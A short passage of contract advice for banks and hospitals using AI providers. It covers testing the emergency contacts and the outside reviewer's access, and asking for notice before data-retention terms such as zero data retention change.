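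The emergency terms need a test too. Someone at the bank should call the provider's contact on a Saturday night, and the outside reviewer should practise opening a planted case. If either takes until Monday, the contract sets too short a deadline at four hours or names the wrong people.

The agreement should also cover changes to the arrangement. If OpenAI moves the bank to Safety Retention, or Anthropic withdraws a hospital's temporary ZDR, staff need enough notice to stop sending confidential material. A customer could ask for ten working days in ordinary cases and accept less during an active attack. The customer should list in advance the projects that will stop, so that staff don't have to check 40 client contracts after notice arrives.
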